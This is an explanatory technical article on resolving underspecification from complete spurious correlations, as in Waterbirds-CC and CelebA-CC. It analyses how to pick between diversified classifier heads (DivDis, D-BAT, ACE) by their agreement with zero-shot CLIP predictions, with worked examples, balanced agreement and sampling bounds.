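# Choosing between classifier heads by their agreement with zero-shot vision-language predictions

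## Why several heads can fit the same labels, and what a zero-shot model could add

An image classifier learns from pictures that people have labelled to assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. A label gives a picture's class but not the property that puts it in that class. Suppose every waterbird in a collection appears against water and every landbird against land. A classifier that uses only the bird and one that uses only the background will both score perfectly on this collection. More pictures of the same sort will not distinguish the two classifiers, but a picture of a duck in a forest will, because the first will output "waterbird" and the second "landbird".

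A classifier trains on labelled pictures, called the source data. It then has to work on the target data, which are unlabelled and follow a different distribution. The kind of bird is the intended concept, the property that the labellers had in mind. The background is a shortcut because it predicts the labels in the source data but not in the target data. When a shortcut predicts every source label correctly, there is a complete spurious correlation, and the source data cannot distinguish the shortcut from the intended concept. One neural network can contain both a classifier that uses the kind of bird and one that uses the background. Most of the network turns the image into a list of numbers, its features, and a small final layer called a head turns the features into a class. Several heads can use the same features, train on the same labels and still give different answers on new images.

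Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, put the difficulty formally. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of classifiers that a training method could produce, and $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ the expected loss of classifier $f$ on the source distribution $p$. The near-optimal set is

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}=\{f\in\mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}_p(f)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

Under a complete spurious correlation, this set contains the shortcut classifier even at $\varepsilon=0$. Holding out part of the labelled data, the usual safeguard, does not help because the held-out images also come from $p$, and any two classifiers in the set make nearly the same predictions on them. Unlabelled target images can show where two classifiers differ, but not which is right.

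Such data also occur naturally. In a well-known collection of chest X-rays, many of the patients with a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) already have a thin chest drain to treat it, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain. Lee and colleagues scored an ordinarily trained classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. The AUC was 0.904 when the diseased patients had drains and 0.717 when they had none, and the patients without drains are the ones who still need the diagnosis.

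The X-ray correlation is incomplete because some diseased patients in the source data have no drain. Most research on shortcuts concerns this milder case and relies on the labelled exceptions. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) points out that without these exceptions, the correct generalisation is "fundamentally underspecified".

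### Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the standard test bed, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the original training set, 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background, so the background does not fully predict the label.

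Images with the same class and the same shortcut value form a group, so Waterbirds has four groups. A classifier's worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. Average accuracy can be high even when a classifier fails completely on some groups. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the Waterbirds training images but wrong on every landbird on water and every waterbird on land. Real networks fail less completely. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network, ResNet-50, in the ordinary way, its test accuracy was 60.0% on the worst group and 97.3% on average, with the groups weighted by their share of the training data.

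Lee and colleagues made the correlation complete by deleting the mismatched groups from the source data, and named the result Waterbirds-CC. The original group counts below come from *Mind the GAP* (2024). The second column of numbers shows those counts after the deletion.

| Group | Original training set | Waterbirds-CC source data | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
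| Landbird on water | 184 | 0 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

(The appendix of *Diversify and Disambiguate* attaches these training counts to the wrong groups, with 3,498 waterbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues, who built the set, give 56 for waterbirds on land, as in the table.)

Removing 240 images leaves 4,555. The original validation set, without its labels, serves as the target data during training. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird in that set evenly between the two backgrounds, so about half of the target images (599 of 1,199) show a bird against the wrong background.

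Ordinary training fails without those 240 images. On Waterbirds-CC, Lee and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 7.0% for a single classifier trained in the usual way, which means it had learned to classify almost purely by background. Two methods designed for shortcuts, JTT and group DRO, reached 26.5% and 47.1%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing. Both methods work by giving more weight to minority images, which Waterbirds-CC doesn't contain.

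CelebA-CC applies the same deletion to faces. CelebA contains over 200,000 pictures of celebrities, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Sagawa and colleagues had used it with blond hair as the class and gender as the shortcut, but Lee and colleagues chose four other pairs. Their classes are an open mouth, with lipstick as the shortcut; attractiveness, with smiling; wavy hair, with high cheekbones; and heavy make-up, with big lips. For each pair, they removed the two minority groups from the source data and left the target data intact. The hair-and-gender task would have suited this deletion poorly because only one of its groups, the 1,387 blond men, is rare. A complete correlation between blond hair and being a woman would also require deleting the 71,629 women who are not blond, the largest group in the training set.

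### How DivDis trains its heads and chooses one

DivDis, the method Lee and colleagues propose for such data, trains several heads on one shared feature extractor, two by default. Each head is trained to predict the source labels, and the objective penalises the mutual information between each pair of heads' predictions on the target images. Mutual information measures how far one prediction can be guessed from the other, and it is zero when the two are statistically independent. A plain reward for disagreement would not work, because a head could invert the other's output on the target images while using the same feature. An optional third term keeps each head's share of predictions per class near a preset proportion, to prevent a head from assigning every target image to one class. The objective is $\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}(h_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j}\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(h_i,h_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(h_i)$,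 where the first term is the error on source labels, the other two are computed on the target images, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set their weights. On the evenly split Waterbirds target data, a perfect bird head and a perfect background head have zero mutual information, so the objective favours this pair, though that does not show how reliably training finds it.

Training ends with heads that all fit the source data. To pick one, Lee and colleagues describe three procedures.

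Active querying, the default method, ranks the target images by how much the heads' outputs differ, $\sum_{i\neq j}|h_i(x)-h_j(x)|$. A person labels the top $m$ images, and the method then selects the head with the highest accuracy on them. In most of the experiments, $m$ is 16.

Random querying has a person label a random sample of target images instead. The labelling can then take place before any head exists, which may be convenient, but many labels go to images on which the heads agree and which therefore cannot rank them. The paper gives a bound for this case: with $N$ heads and a gap $\Delta$ between the error rates of the best and the second-best head,

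$$m=\frac{2(\log 2N-\log\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random labels suffice to find the best head with probability at least $1-\delta$. For two heads, an error gap of one half and a 5% risk of a wrong choice, that comes to 36 labels. The bound is loose here. If one head is a perfect bird classifier and the other a perfect background classifier, a single mismatched image settles the choice, and the chance that five random target images include no mismatched one is about 3%.

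A person can choose between two heads without target labels by inspecting their Grad-CAM maps, which highlight the regions of an image on which a network's output depends most. The person compares the two maps for one source image and keeps the head whose map falls on the right object. Lee and colleagues demonstrate this on composite pictures that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, with digit and vehicle completely correlated in the source data. Both heads predict the same class, but one map covers the digit and the other covers the vehicle. The comparison could be automated for datasets that include object outlines, but people have to draw those outlines, and someone must still decide that the vehicle is the relevant object.

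Choosing between heads takes few labels. On the same composite pictures, active querying found the better head with one label, while random querying worked with a budget of 32. On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, Lee and colleagues varied the number of labelled target images from 4 to 128 and compared DivDis with two baselines given the same number. One was ordinary training with minority images added to the source data. The other was deep feature reweighting, which trains a network on the source data and then refits its last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. DivDis with 4 labels had a higher worst-group accuracy than either baseline with 128. The comparison slightly favours DivDis, which had also trained on the unlabelled target images, but the gap arose mainly because the baselines had to learn a new decision boundary from their labels, whereas DivDis used its labels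 only to choose between two boundaries it had already learned.

Choosing a head can therefore be treated as a separate problem. Every procedure that picks the best head gives the same final accuracy, so these procedures differ only in the resources they need. All of them use a person's knowledge of what the classes mean, which comes from outside the source images and their labels.

### Classifying images from the class names alone

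The dataset usually contains some of that knowledge. Most image collections store each label as a number, with a file that gives the class name for each number. Ordinary training uses only the numbers. But "waterbird" names a kind of bird, and a model that connects words with pictures might use that name to resolve what the source images leave open.

CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), is such a model. Its image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and its text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. The two networks were trained together on pictures paired with texts, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Training raised the similarity between each picture's vector and the vector of its own text, and lowered its similarity to the vectors of the other texts in the batch.

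To classify a picture with CLIP, one first writes a short text for every class, called a prompt. The default template is "A photo of a {label}.", with the class name in the gap. The text encoder turns each prompt into a vector, once, and these vectors serve for every picture that follows. The image encoder turns the picture into a vector. Then one computes the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and each prompt's vector, which is the cosine of the angle between them, and the class with the highest value wins. With $\phi$ for the image encoder, $\psi$ for the text encoder and $t_k$ for the prompt of class $k$, the prediction for image $x$ is

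$$\hat{y}(x)=\underset{k}{\arg\max}\;\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\psi(t_k)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\psi(t_k)\rVert}.$$

This prediction is called zero-shot because the model has had no training on the task and no labelled example of either class. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) still uses the formula in this form, and Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Rank Pre-trained Vision-Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, apply it to any model with a matched pair of encoders, not only CLIP.

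Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.27 to "A photo of a landbird." and 0.25 to "A photo of a waterbird.", so the prediction is landbird. CLIP can also turn similarities into probabilities by multiplying them by a learned factor and applying the softmax function, which exponentiates the values and rescales them to sum to one. With a factor of 100, the largest that training allowed, the gap of 0.02 gives landbird a probability of 88%. The conversion never changes which class ranks first, so a method that uses only the top class can skip it.

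With two classes, the zero-shot procedure is a linear classifier on image features, like a final layer trained on labels, except that its weights come from two phrases. The weights are the waterbird prompt vector minus the landbird prompt vector, after both are scaled to length one. The procedure classifies a picture as a waterbird if the picture's own vector has a positive dot product with this difference. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* notes that a name specifies a visual concept directly, whereas a learner that has only examples must infer the concept, and "many different hypotheses can be consistent with the data".

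Averaged over 20 datasets, CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which uses only the class names, did as well as a linear classifier trained on the same features with four labelled examples per class. The equivalent number of examples varied widely, from fewer than one per class on two datasets to an estimated 184 on another. CLIP was also weak on specialised tasks such as classifying satellite images and detecting tumours. These figures do not transfer directly to the choice between heads, since the comparison used ordinary labelled examples, while the four target labels that worked so well for DivDis came from images picked because the heads disagreed on them.

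The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of everyday objects, the default template raised CLIP's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare class name, and averaging the text vectors of 80 different templates added another 3.5 points. Ding and colleagues note that the best template for one model may not be the best for another. Without target labels, one can't directly measure which template suits the task, so anyone using zero-shot predictions in place of labels has to choose the wording in advance or compare templates indirectly.

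The rule under study is to keep the head that agrees most often with the zero-shot predictions on the target images. The zero-shot model, here called the selector, replaces the person in DivDis's selection step and needs only the class names and the unlabelled images already used to train the heads. Its predictions may be wrong, and with two heads and two classes, the rule picks the intended head only if the selector agrees with that head on more than half of the images where the heads differ. CLIP was not trained on the Waterbirds source data, so it cannot have learned the background rule there. But according to the 2021 paper, a zero-shot model can still exploit a spurious correlation that its own training data share with the task, and internet pictures of ducks presumably often show water.

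## The agreement score and the condition for a correct choice

The rule compares heads by a single number. Write $h(x)$ for the class that head $h$ outputs on target image $x$, and $s(x)$ for the selector's zero-shot prediction on that image. Over $T$ target images, the agreement score is the share on which the two coincide:

$$A(h)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[h(x_t)=s(x_t)].$$

The bracket counts 1 when the classes match and 0 when they differ, and the rule keeps the head with the highest score.

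Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, use the same quantity for another purpose, to estimate the error rates of several classifiers without labels. With two classes, two classifiers agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. If classifier $i$ errs on a share $e_i$ of the images, classifier $j$ on a share $e_j$, and both err together on a share $e_{ij}$, their agreement rate is

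$$a_{ij}=1-e_i-e_j+2e_{ij}.$$

Because of the last term, a high agreement rate need not mean high accuracy: two classifiers that make the same mistakes agree on them.

### Why only the disagreements count

Suppose there are two classes and two exact heads. The intended head $h_1$ outputs the intended concept on every target image, and the shortcut head $h_2$ outputs the shortcut. Trained heads only approximate this.

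The disagreement set contains the target images that the two heads classify differently. Its share of the target data is the mix rate $r$, a term from Daniels and colleagues. The set has two cells. On Waterbirds, one cell holds the images that the bird head classifies as landbirds and the background head classifies as waterbirds. Since the heads are exact, these are the landbirds on water. The other cell holds the waterbirds on land. Anyone with the two heads can find the cells and count their images without target labels.

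Let $q$ be the share of the disagreement set on which the selector sides with the intended head, and let $c$ be the share of all target images on which both heads and the selector give the same class. With two classes, the selector must side with exactly one head wherever the heads differ. So

$$A(h_1)=c+rq,\qquad A(h_2)=c+r(1-q),$$

and the difference is

$$A(h_1)-A(h_2)=r(2q-1).$$

Images on which the heads agree contribute $c$ to both scores, so they don't affect which head scores higher. The rule picks the intended head exactly when $q$ exceeds 1/2. The mix rate affects only the size of the gap between the scores.

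The error identity gives the same result. The intended head never errs, the shortcut head errs on a share $r$, and the shortcut head and the selector err together on a share $r(1-q)$. The identity also implies that if the selector's errors are independent of the shortcut head's, the selector is as accurate on the disagreement set as anywhere else, and any selector better than chance would pick the right head. The rule can fail when the selector errs mostly where the shortcut head errs, for instance because the selector also responds to the background.

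### A worked example

Suppose the 1,000 target images consist of 400 landbirds on water, 100 waterbirds on land, and 500 birds on matching backgrounds. Daniels and colleagues report the same cell shares, 0.4 and 0.1, for Waterbirds-CC. The mix rate is 0.5. Suppose also that the selector correctly classifies 475 of the 500 matched images, or 95%.

If the selector is right on 70% of the landbirds on water and 40% of the waterbirds on land, it agrees with the bird head on 280 + 40 = 320 of the 500 disagreements, and $q$ is 0.64. The bird head's agreement score is (475 + 320)/1,000 = 0.795, and the background head's is (475 + 180)/1,000 = 0.655. The gap of 0.14 equals $0.5\times(2\times0.64-1)$. The rule keeps the bird head, even though the selector is wrong about most waterbirds on land.

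If the two cell accuracies fall to 45% and 30%, the selector agrees with the bird head on 180 + 30 = 210 disagreements, so $q$ is 0.42. The bird head's agreement score is 0.685 and the background head's is 0.765, so the rule keeps the background head. The selector still classifies 95% of the matched images correctly, and its overall accuracy is 68.5%, well above guessing.

Someone without labels can't tell from the scores alone whether the choice is correct. They see a 64% majority for one head in the first case and a 58% majority for the other head in the second. If the labellers had intended the labels to describe the background, the same images, heads and selector would have produced the same counts, and the head with the 58% majority would have been the correct choice. The premise that $q$ exceeds 1/2 therefore has to come from knowledge about the selector and the task.

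### Class bias and balanced agreement

A selector can also pick the right head without using the image. If it outputs "landbird" for every image, it agrees with the bird head on all 400 landbirds on water and with the background head on all 100 waterbirds on land, so $q$ is 0.8 and the rule keeps the bird head. If it outputs "waterbird" for every image, $q$ is 0.2 and the rule keeps the background head. With either selector, the choice depends only on which cell is larger.

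Real selectors are not constant, but they can favour one class. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes CLIP's zero-shot classifier as a logistic regression with no bias term. In a classifier trained on the task, the bias term adjusts how readily each class is output. CLIP lacks this adjustment, so if the landbird prompt happens to lie slightly closer to photographs in general, the selector will output "landbird" too often. The effect can be large when one cell dominates. Daniels and colleagues use a version of CelebA-CC in which hair colour is the intended concept and gender the shortcut. Dark-haired women make up 49% of the target images and blond men 1%. A selector that output "not blond" for every face would have a $q$ of 0.98.

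Balanced agreement removes this advantage by giving the cells equal weight. Let $q_a$ be the selector's rate of siding with $h_1$ among the images that $h_1$ classifies as landbirds and $h_2$ as waterbirds, and $q_b$ its rate in the other cell. Then

$$B(h_1)=\tfrac12(q_a+q_b),\qquad B(h_2)=1-B(h_1).$$

The heads' outputs define the cells, so the calculation needs no labels. A constant selector agrees with $h_1$ on all of one cell and none of the other, so both heads get an agreement score of exactly 1/2.

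| Selector | Accuracy, landbirds on water | Accuracy, waterbirds on land | $q$ | $A(h_1)-A(h_2)$ | $B(h_1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful example | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.64 | +0.14 | 0.55 |
| Failing example | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.42 | −0.08 | 0.375 |
| Always "landbird" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | +0.30 | 0.50 |
| Always "waterbird" | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.50 |
| Leans to "landbird" | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.56 | +0.06 | 0.425 |
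| Leans to "waterbird" | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.46 | −0.04 | 0.625 |

In the last two rows, the two measures pick different heads. The selector that leans to "landbird" outputs "landbird" on 65% of the landbirds on water and 80% of the waterbirds on land. Its output follows the background more than the bird, and plain agreement picks the bird head only because there are four times as many landbirds on water as waterbirds on land. The selector that leans to "waterbird" outputs "waterbird" on 65% of the landbirds on water and 90% of the waterbirds on land, so it responds to the bird, and balanced agreement picks the correct head while plain agreement does not. In general, $B(h_1)$ exceeds 1/2 exactly when the selector outputs "landbird" at a higher rate on the cell where $h_1$ outputs "landbird" than on the other cell.

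With exact heads, $B(h_1)$ is the selector's balanced accuracy on the disagreement set. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, define balanced accuracy, $\pi$, as the average of a classifier's accuracy on true positives and its accuracy on true negatives. They code the two classes as +1 and −1 and prove that, if two classifiers err independently given the true class, the covariance of their outputs is

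$$(2\pi_i-1)(2\pi_j-1)(1-b^2),$$

where $b$ is the share of positives minus the share of negatives. Under that assumption, a selector with balanced accuracy above 1/2 has the larger covariance with the better head. Covariance also gives a constant selector no influence, because anything has zero covariance with a constant.

Neither correction helps if the selector follows the shortcut. Parisi and colleagues analyse a "cartel", a group of classifiers that all predict some target other than the truth. The covariance between two members depends on how well each predicts the cartel's target, not on their accuracy on the true labels. A selector that responds to backgrounds forms a cartel of two with the background head. So in the failing example, balanced agreement picks the background head, as plain agreement does.

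Balancing also adds noise, because the smaller cell gets half the weight. With cells of 400 and 100 images, the standard error of $B(h_1)$ is at most 0.028, compared with 0.022 for $q$. With cells of 490 and 10, as in 1,000 images from the hair-colour task, the standard error of $B(h_1)$ can reach 0.080.

### How accurate the selector has to be

Published accuracies usually cover a whole test set, and only $q$ matters for the choice. The two are related. If the selector's accuracy is $m$ on the matched images and $q$ on the disagreements, its overall accuracy is

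$$a=(1-r)m+rq.$$

Since $m$ can't exceed 1, $rq$ is at least $a-(1-r)$. It follows that

$$a>1-\frac r2\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q>\frac12.$$

At a mix rate $r$ of 0.5, an overall accuracy above 75% guarantees that the selector makes the right choice. The accuracy must be above 95% at a mix rate of 0.1, but only above 50% at a mix rate of 1, where the heads disagree on every image. No lower threshold on overall accuracy alone can guarantee the right choice, because a selector that is perfect on matched images and right on half of the disagreements has an accuracy of exactly $1-r/2$.

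The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A selector with 70% accuracy on matched images and a $q$ of 0.64 is only 67% accurate overall, but it still picks the right head. Knowing $m$ lowers the threshold to $(1-r)m+r/2$, which is 72.5% for $m=0.95$ and $r=0.5$. The labelled source images are all matched when the spurious correlation is complete, so they can be used to estimate $m$ if the matched target images look like them.

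The condition is easy to misapply in two ways. The first is to use an agreement score in place of the accuracy $a$. The score may measure agreement with the wrong head, as in the failing example, where the background head scored 0.765, above the threshold of 0.75. The second is to use a mix rate from different data than the accuracy was measured on. Averages on Waterbirds often weight the four groups by their shares of the original training set, where about 5% of the images are mismatched, so the threshold for such an average is 0.975.

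Accuracies for the separate groups are more useful. Each cell corresponds to one mismatched group, so $q$ is the average of the two group accuracies, weighted by cell size in the target data. If both accuracies exceed 1/2, then $q$ does too, regardless of the cell sizes.

### Sampling error

So far $q$ has been the share for the target distribution as a whole. With a finite sample of $n$ disagreement images, the observed share may fall on the other side of 1/2. If the images are independent draws and the true $q$ is above 1/2, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives

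$$\Pr[\text{wrong head}]\le e^{-2n(q-1/2)^2}.$$

Each disagreement image acts as one vote for a head. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) bounds the error of a majority vote among $n$ paid labellers with average error rate $\bar\eta$ by $2e^{-n(1-2\bar\eta)^2/2}$. Substituting $1-q$ for $\bar\eta$ gives the same exponent. The votes in that paper come from many people labelling one image, whereas here they come from one selector applied to many images and decide a single choice between heads.

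For $q=0.64$, the bound is 14% with 50 disagreement images, 2% with 100 and about three in a billion with 500. Guaranteeing a risk of at most 5% takes 77 disagreement images, or about 154 target images at a mix rate of 0.5. A selector with $q=0.55$ needs 600 for the same guarantee. Unlabelled images are usually easy to collect, so sampling error is rarely the main obstacle.

When $q$ is below 1/2, the same inequality bounds the probability of picking the right head. At $q=0.42$, that probability is at most 28% with 100 disagreement images, 0.2% with 500 and about three in a million with 1,000. More data therefore make the wrong choice more likely. For example, a selector that misclassifies every gull against the sea will repeat the error on each new one, so a larger sample measures the error more precisely without correcting it.

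### Why a weak selector can still help

The rule uses the zero-shot selector's predictions together to make one choice between two heads, then discards them. The final accuracy is therefore that of the chosen head, even though a selector with $q=0.64$ would itself misclassify 36% of the mismatched images. On Waterbirds-CC, the head that Lee and colleagues selected with target labels reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% and an average of 87.6%. A zero-shot selector that picked the same head would give the same figures.

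Training a new classifier on the selector's predictions would be riskier, because the classifier could learn the selector's systematic errors, whereas the heads were already trained on correct source labels.

There is some evidence that weak stand-in labels are risky even for ranking. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) ranks classifiers against machine-made "pseudo-gold" labels and concludes that these labels must be highly accurate. The quality of the labels correlated with how well they ranked the classifiers. The correlation was weak for accuracy and precision, which hardly varied across the seven sets of labels, and stronger for recall and specificity. Choosing between an intended head and a shortcut head is easier than most rankings because the two differ so much. Their true accuracies differ by $r$, and the selector multiplies this difference by $2q-1$. In the successful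 example, a difference of 50 percentage points shrinks to 14. A one-point difference between two ordinary classifiers would shrink by the same factor to 0.28 points, which sampling noise could easily hide.

### Soft scores

The agreement score ignores how strongly the selector favors one class over the other, while a soft score takes this into account. For an image in the disagreement set, let $g(x)$ be the cosine similarity between the image and the prompt for $h_1$'s class, minus the similarity for $h_2$'s class. The selector picks $h_1$'s class when $g(x)$ is positive. With two classes and CLIP's learned scale factor $\tau$, it assigns $h_1$'s class the probability $1/(1+e^{-\tau g(x)})$.

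One soft score is the mean probability that the selector gives to a head's outputs. Another is the mean log-likelihood, the average logarithm of that probability. Images on which the heads agree cancel in both, as they do for plain agreement, because both heads output the same class and receive the same probability. Averaging over the disagreement set $D$, the gaps between the intended and the shortcut head are

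$$r\,\mathbb{E}_D\!\left[\frac{2}{1+e^{-\tau g}}-1\right]\quad\text{and}\quad r\,\tau\,\mathbb{E}_D[g].$$

The scale factor multiplies the whole log-likelihood gap, so it cannot change which head scores higher, and the head with the higher average similarity is always chosen. The scale factor can change the choice based on mean probability. When it is very large, every image counts as nearly a full vote, and the result approaches plain agreement. When it is very small, the probabilities become almost linear in $g$, and the choice approaches that of the log-likelihood.

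The scores can disagree on the same images. Suppose three disagreement images favour the intended head by 0.02 each and two favour the shortcut head by 0.04 each. Plain agreement picks the intended head by three votes to two. With a scale factor of 100, the mean probability also picks it, at 0.54. The log-likelihood picks the shortcut head because the gaps sum to −0.02. It gives more weight to images with larger gaps, which helps if those gaps come from a clear view of the bird but hurts if they come from a wide expanse of sea.

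The log-likelihood allows an exact correction for class bias. If one prompt is closer to every image by a fixed amount $\delta$, $g$ rises by $\delta$ in one cell and falls by $\delta$ in the other, so the average of the two cell means does not change. Balanced agreement on plain votes can change, because a shift in similarity can flip different numbers of votes in the two cells.

One could instead score the selector's predicted class under each head's own probabilities, but the matched images would then no longer cancel. If both heads correctly output "landbird" but one gives it a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.80, the more confident head gains 0.21 in log-likelihood over the other, even though the image doesn't show whether either head relies on the bird or the background.

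### Confidence filtering

One can also compute agreement only on images where the selector's confidence exceeds a threshold. This raises $q$ only if the selector's more confident predictions are also more accurate on the disagreement set. Confident predictions are usually more accurate, but often not on difficult groups.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested such filtering on five image and text datasets, using conventionally trained classifiers rather than zero-shot models. Average accuracy rose on all five as the classifiers abstained more often. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell, so the more confident predictions in that group were more often wrong. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. The worst groups contained disproportionately many confident errors.

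Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which equals the confidence when a prediction is right and minus the confidence when it is wrong. Filtering removes the images with margins near zero. If the margin distribution is symmetric and the shape of its left side meets a certain condition, filtering raises accuracy that was above 1/2 and lowers accuracy that was below 1/2.

For example, suppose the selector's margins on the disagreement set follow a normal distribution, which meets the condition, and the filter drops every image whose confidence is below one standard deviation. A $q$ of 0.64 then rises to about 0.75, while a $q$ of 0.42 falls to about 0.35. Under these conditions, filtering widens the selector's existing majority, so it cannot correct a wrong one. The selector's overall accuracy on the remaining images may still rise in the failing case, because its accuracy on the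 matched images improves.

### More than two classes

With two classes, the selector has to side with one head on every disagreement. With three or more, it can output a class that neither head gave. Let $q$ again be the share of the disagreement set on which it sides with the intended head, and $q'$ the share on which it sides with the shortcut head. The remaining share, $1-q-q'$, adds to neither score, and the gap becomes

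$$A(h_1)-A(h_2)=r(q-q').$$

The selector now chooses the intended head when $q$ exceeds $q'$, even if $q$ is below 1/2. For example, it chooses correctly if it agrees with the intended head on 35% of the inputs where the heads disagree, with the shortcut head on 25% and with neither on 40%. An overall accuracy above $1-r/2$ is still sufficient, because it implies that $q$ is above 1/2 and therefore above $q'$. The sampling bound becomes $e^{-n(q-q')^2/2}$, which reduces to the earlier one when $q'=1-q$.

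Comparing only the prompts of the two heads' predicted classes, and voting for the one closer to the image, avoids the lost votes on disagreement images. The log-likelihood already does this, because the softmax probabilities of the two classes share a denominator that cancels in their ratio, so the other classes have no effect. The extra votes may be unreliable, though, since they come from images for which the selector ranked a third class highest.

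Balanced agreement becomes harder to use as classes are added. With $K$ classes there are $K(K-1)$ possible cells, which means 2 for two classes, 90 for ten and 9,900 for a hundred. As long as every cell contains images, a constant selector still gains nothing from equal weighting, because for each cell in which it agrees with $h_1$ there is another, with the two heads' predictions swapped, in which it agrees with $h_2$. With many classes, however, some cells will be empty, and others will hold one or two images that carry as much weight as hundreds in another cell.

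### More than two heads

With two classes and several heads, the earlier formula applies to every pair of heads. If heads $i$ and $j$ disagree on a share $r_{ij}$ of the target images, and the selector agrees with $i$ on a share $q_{ij}$ of those, then $A(h_i)-A(h_j)=r_{ij}(2q_{ij}-1)$. The intended head is chosen when, for each other head, the selector agrees with the intended head on more than half of the images where the two heads disagree.

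Choosing from a larger set of heads requires somewhat more data. The bound that Lee and colleagues prove for random labels also holds when the selector's predictions replace the labels, but it then guarantees finding the head with the highest expected agreement. For an agreement gap of 0.14 and a 5% risk of error, the bound requires 448 target images with two heads and 683 with twenty.

A more serious difficulty is that an extra head may match the selector's errors. The earlier selector was right on 70% of the landbirds on water and 40% of the waterbirds on land. Suppose a third head outputs "waterbird" only for waterbirds on water. This head fits the Waterbirds-CC source data perfectly. On the target images, it outputs "landbird" throughout the disagreement set, so it agrees with the selector on 280 landbirds on water and 60 waterbirds on land. Its score is (475 + 280 + 60)/1,000 = 0.815,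 above the bird head's 0.795, so the rule keeps it even though it misclassifies every waterbird on land.

Balanced agreement can't be used to compare the third head with the bird head, because they disagree only on waterbirds on land, which leaves one of their two cells empty. A fourth head, which outputs "waterbird" when the bird is a waterbird, the background is water, or both, differs from the bird head only on landbirds on water. These four heads cover every way of combining bird and background that fits the source labels. If all four are candidates, the chosen head is the one that matches the selector's majority output in each cell. The bird head is chosen only if the selector is right on more than half of the landbirds on water and more than half of the waterbirds on land.

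## Whether the intended classifier is among the candidates

The calculations so far assumed that one candidate reproduces the intended concept. When none does, even a perfect selector can return only the best of the available heads. Lee and colleagues measured on Waterbirds-CC how little selection helps in that case. An ordinary ensemble of two classifiers, trained with no term for disagreement, had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%, and using target labels to choose between its members raised this to 36.0%. Choosing the same way between two DivDis heads gave 82.4%.

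Ordinary training tends to find the same easy solution each time, so a method has to make the heads differ. All the methods below use the unlabelled target images to do this. How much the heads should differ depends on the true mix rate, which nobody knows without labels.

### What each training loss assumes about the target data

While DivDis favours statistically independent outputs, D-BAT, a method by Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, pushes for disagreement on every target image. It trains two separate networks in sequence (each plays the part of a head here). The first learns the source labels in the ordinary way. The second learns the same labels but pays a penalty on each target image,

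$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\big),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two networks give to "waterbird". The expression in the large brackets is the probability that the networks disagree if each draws its class at random from its own probabilities. The penalty is zero when they are certain to disagree and grows without limit as agreement becomes certain.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simplified case with two binary features, such as colour and shape, that predict the source labels equally well. If the first network uses only colour, the second will use only shape. The proof requires target data in which the features occur in new combinations.

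ACE, the method of Daniels and colleagues, trains its heads to disagree on only part of the target data. The user sets a lower bound on the mix rate. In each training batch, ACE ranks the target images by the probability that the first head outputs "landbird" and the second "waterbird", or the reverse. It takes the top images, up to the share set by the bound, and trains both heads to give those conflicting outputs more confidently. With a bound of 0.5 and a batch of 64 target images, it takes 32 and leaves the other 32 out of the target loss. The bound starts at zero and rises during training, so the heads first separate on the images where they already differ most.

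Daniels and colleagues then worked out when the true concepts, here an exact bird head and an exact background head, reach the lowest possible value of each loss:

- For D-BAT, the mix rate has to be 1. At any lower rate the exact heads agree on some target images, and the penalty there is infinite.
- For DivDis, the mix rate has to equal $r^*=a(1-b)+(1-a)b$, where $a$ is the share of target images that show landbirds and $b$ the share with land backgrounds.
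- For ACE, the lower bound for each disagreement cell must not exceed that cell's true share.

On Waterbirds-CC, $a$ is 0.79 and $b$ is 0.50, so $r^*$ is 0.50, which matches the actual mix rate. The hair-colour version of CelebA-CC also has a mix rate of 0.5, but its classes are unbalanced and $r^*$ is 0.59, so DivDis's condition fails there.

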